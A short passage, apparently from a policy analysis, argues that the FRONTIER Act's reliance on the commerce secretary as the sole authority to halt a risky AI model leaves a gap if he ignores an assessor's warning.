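A captured authority could also fail by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act gives private assessors 72 hours to warn the commerce secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk. If he ignored the warning, no other federal official could halt the model on that ground, because the bill makes his order the only lawful way to do it. He must give written reasons for a final order to halt a model, but he can leave one running without explaining why.
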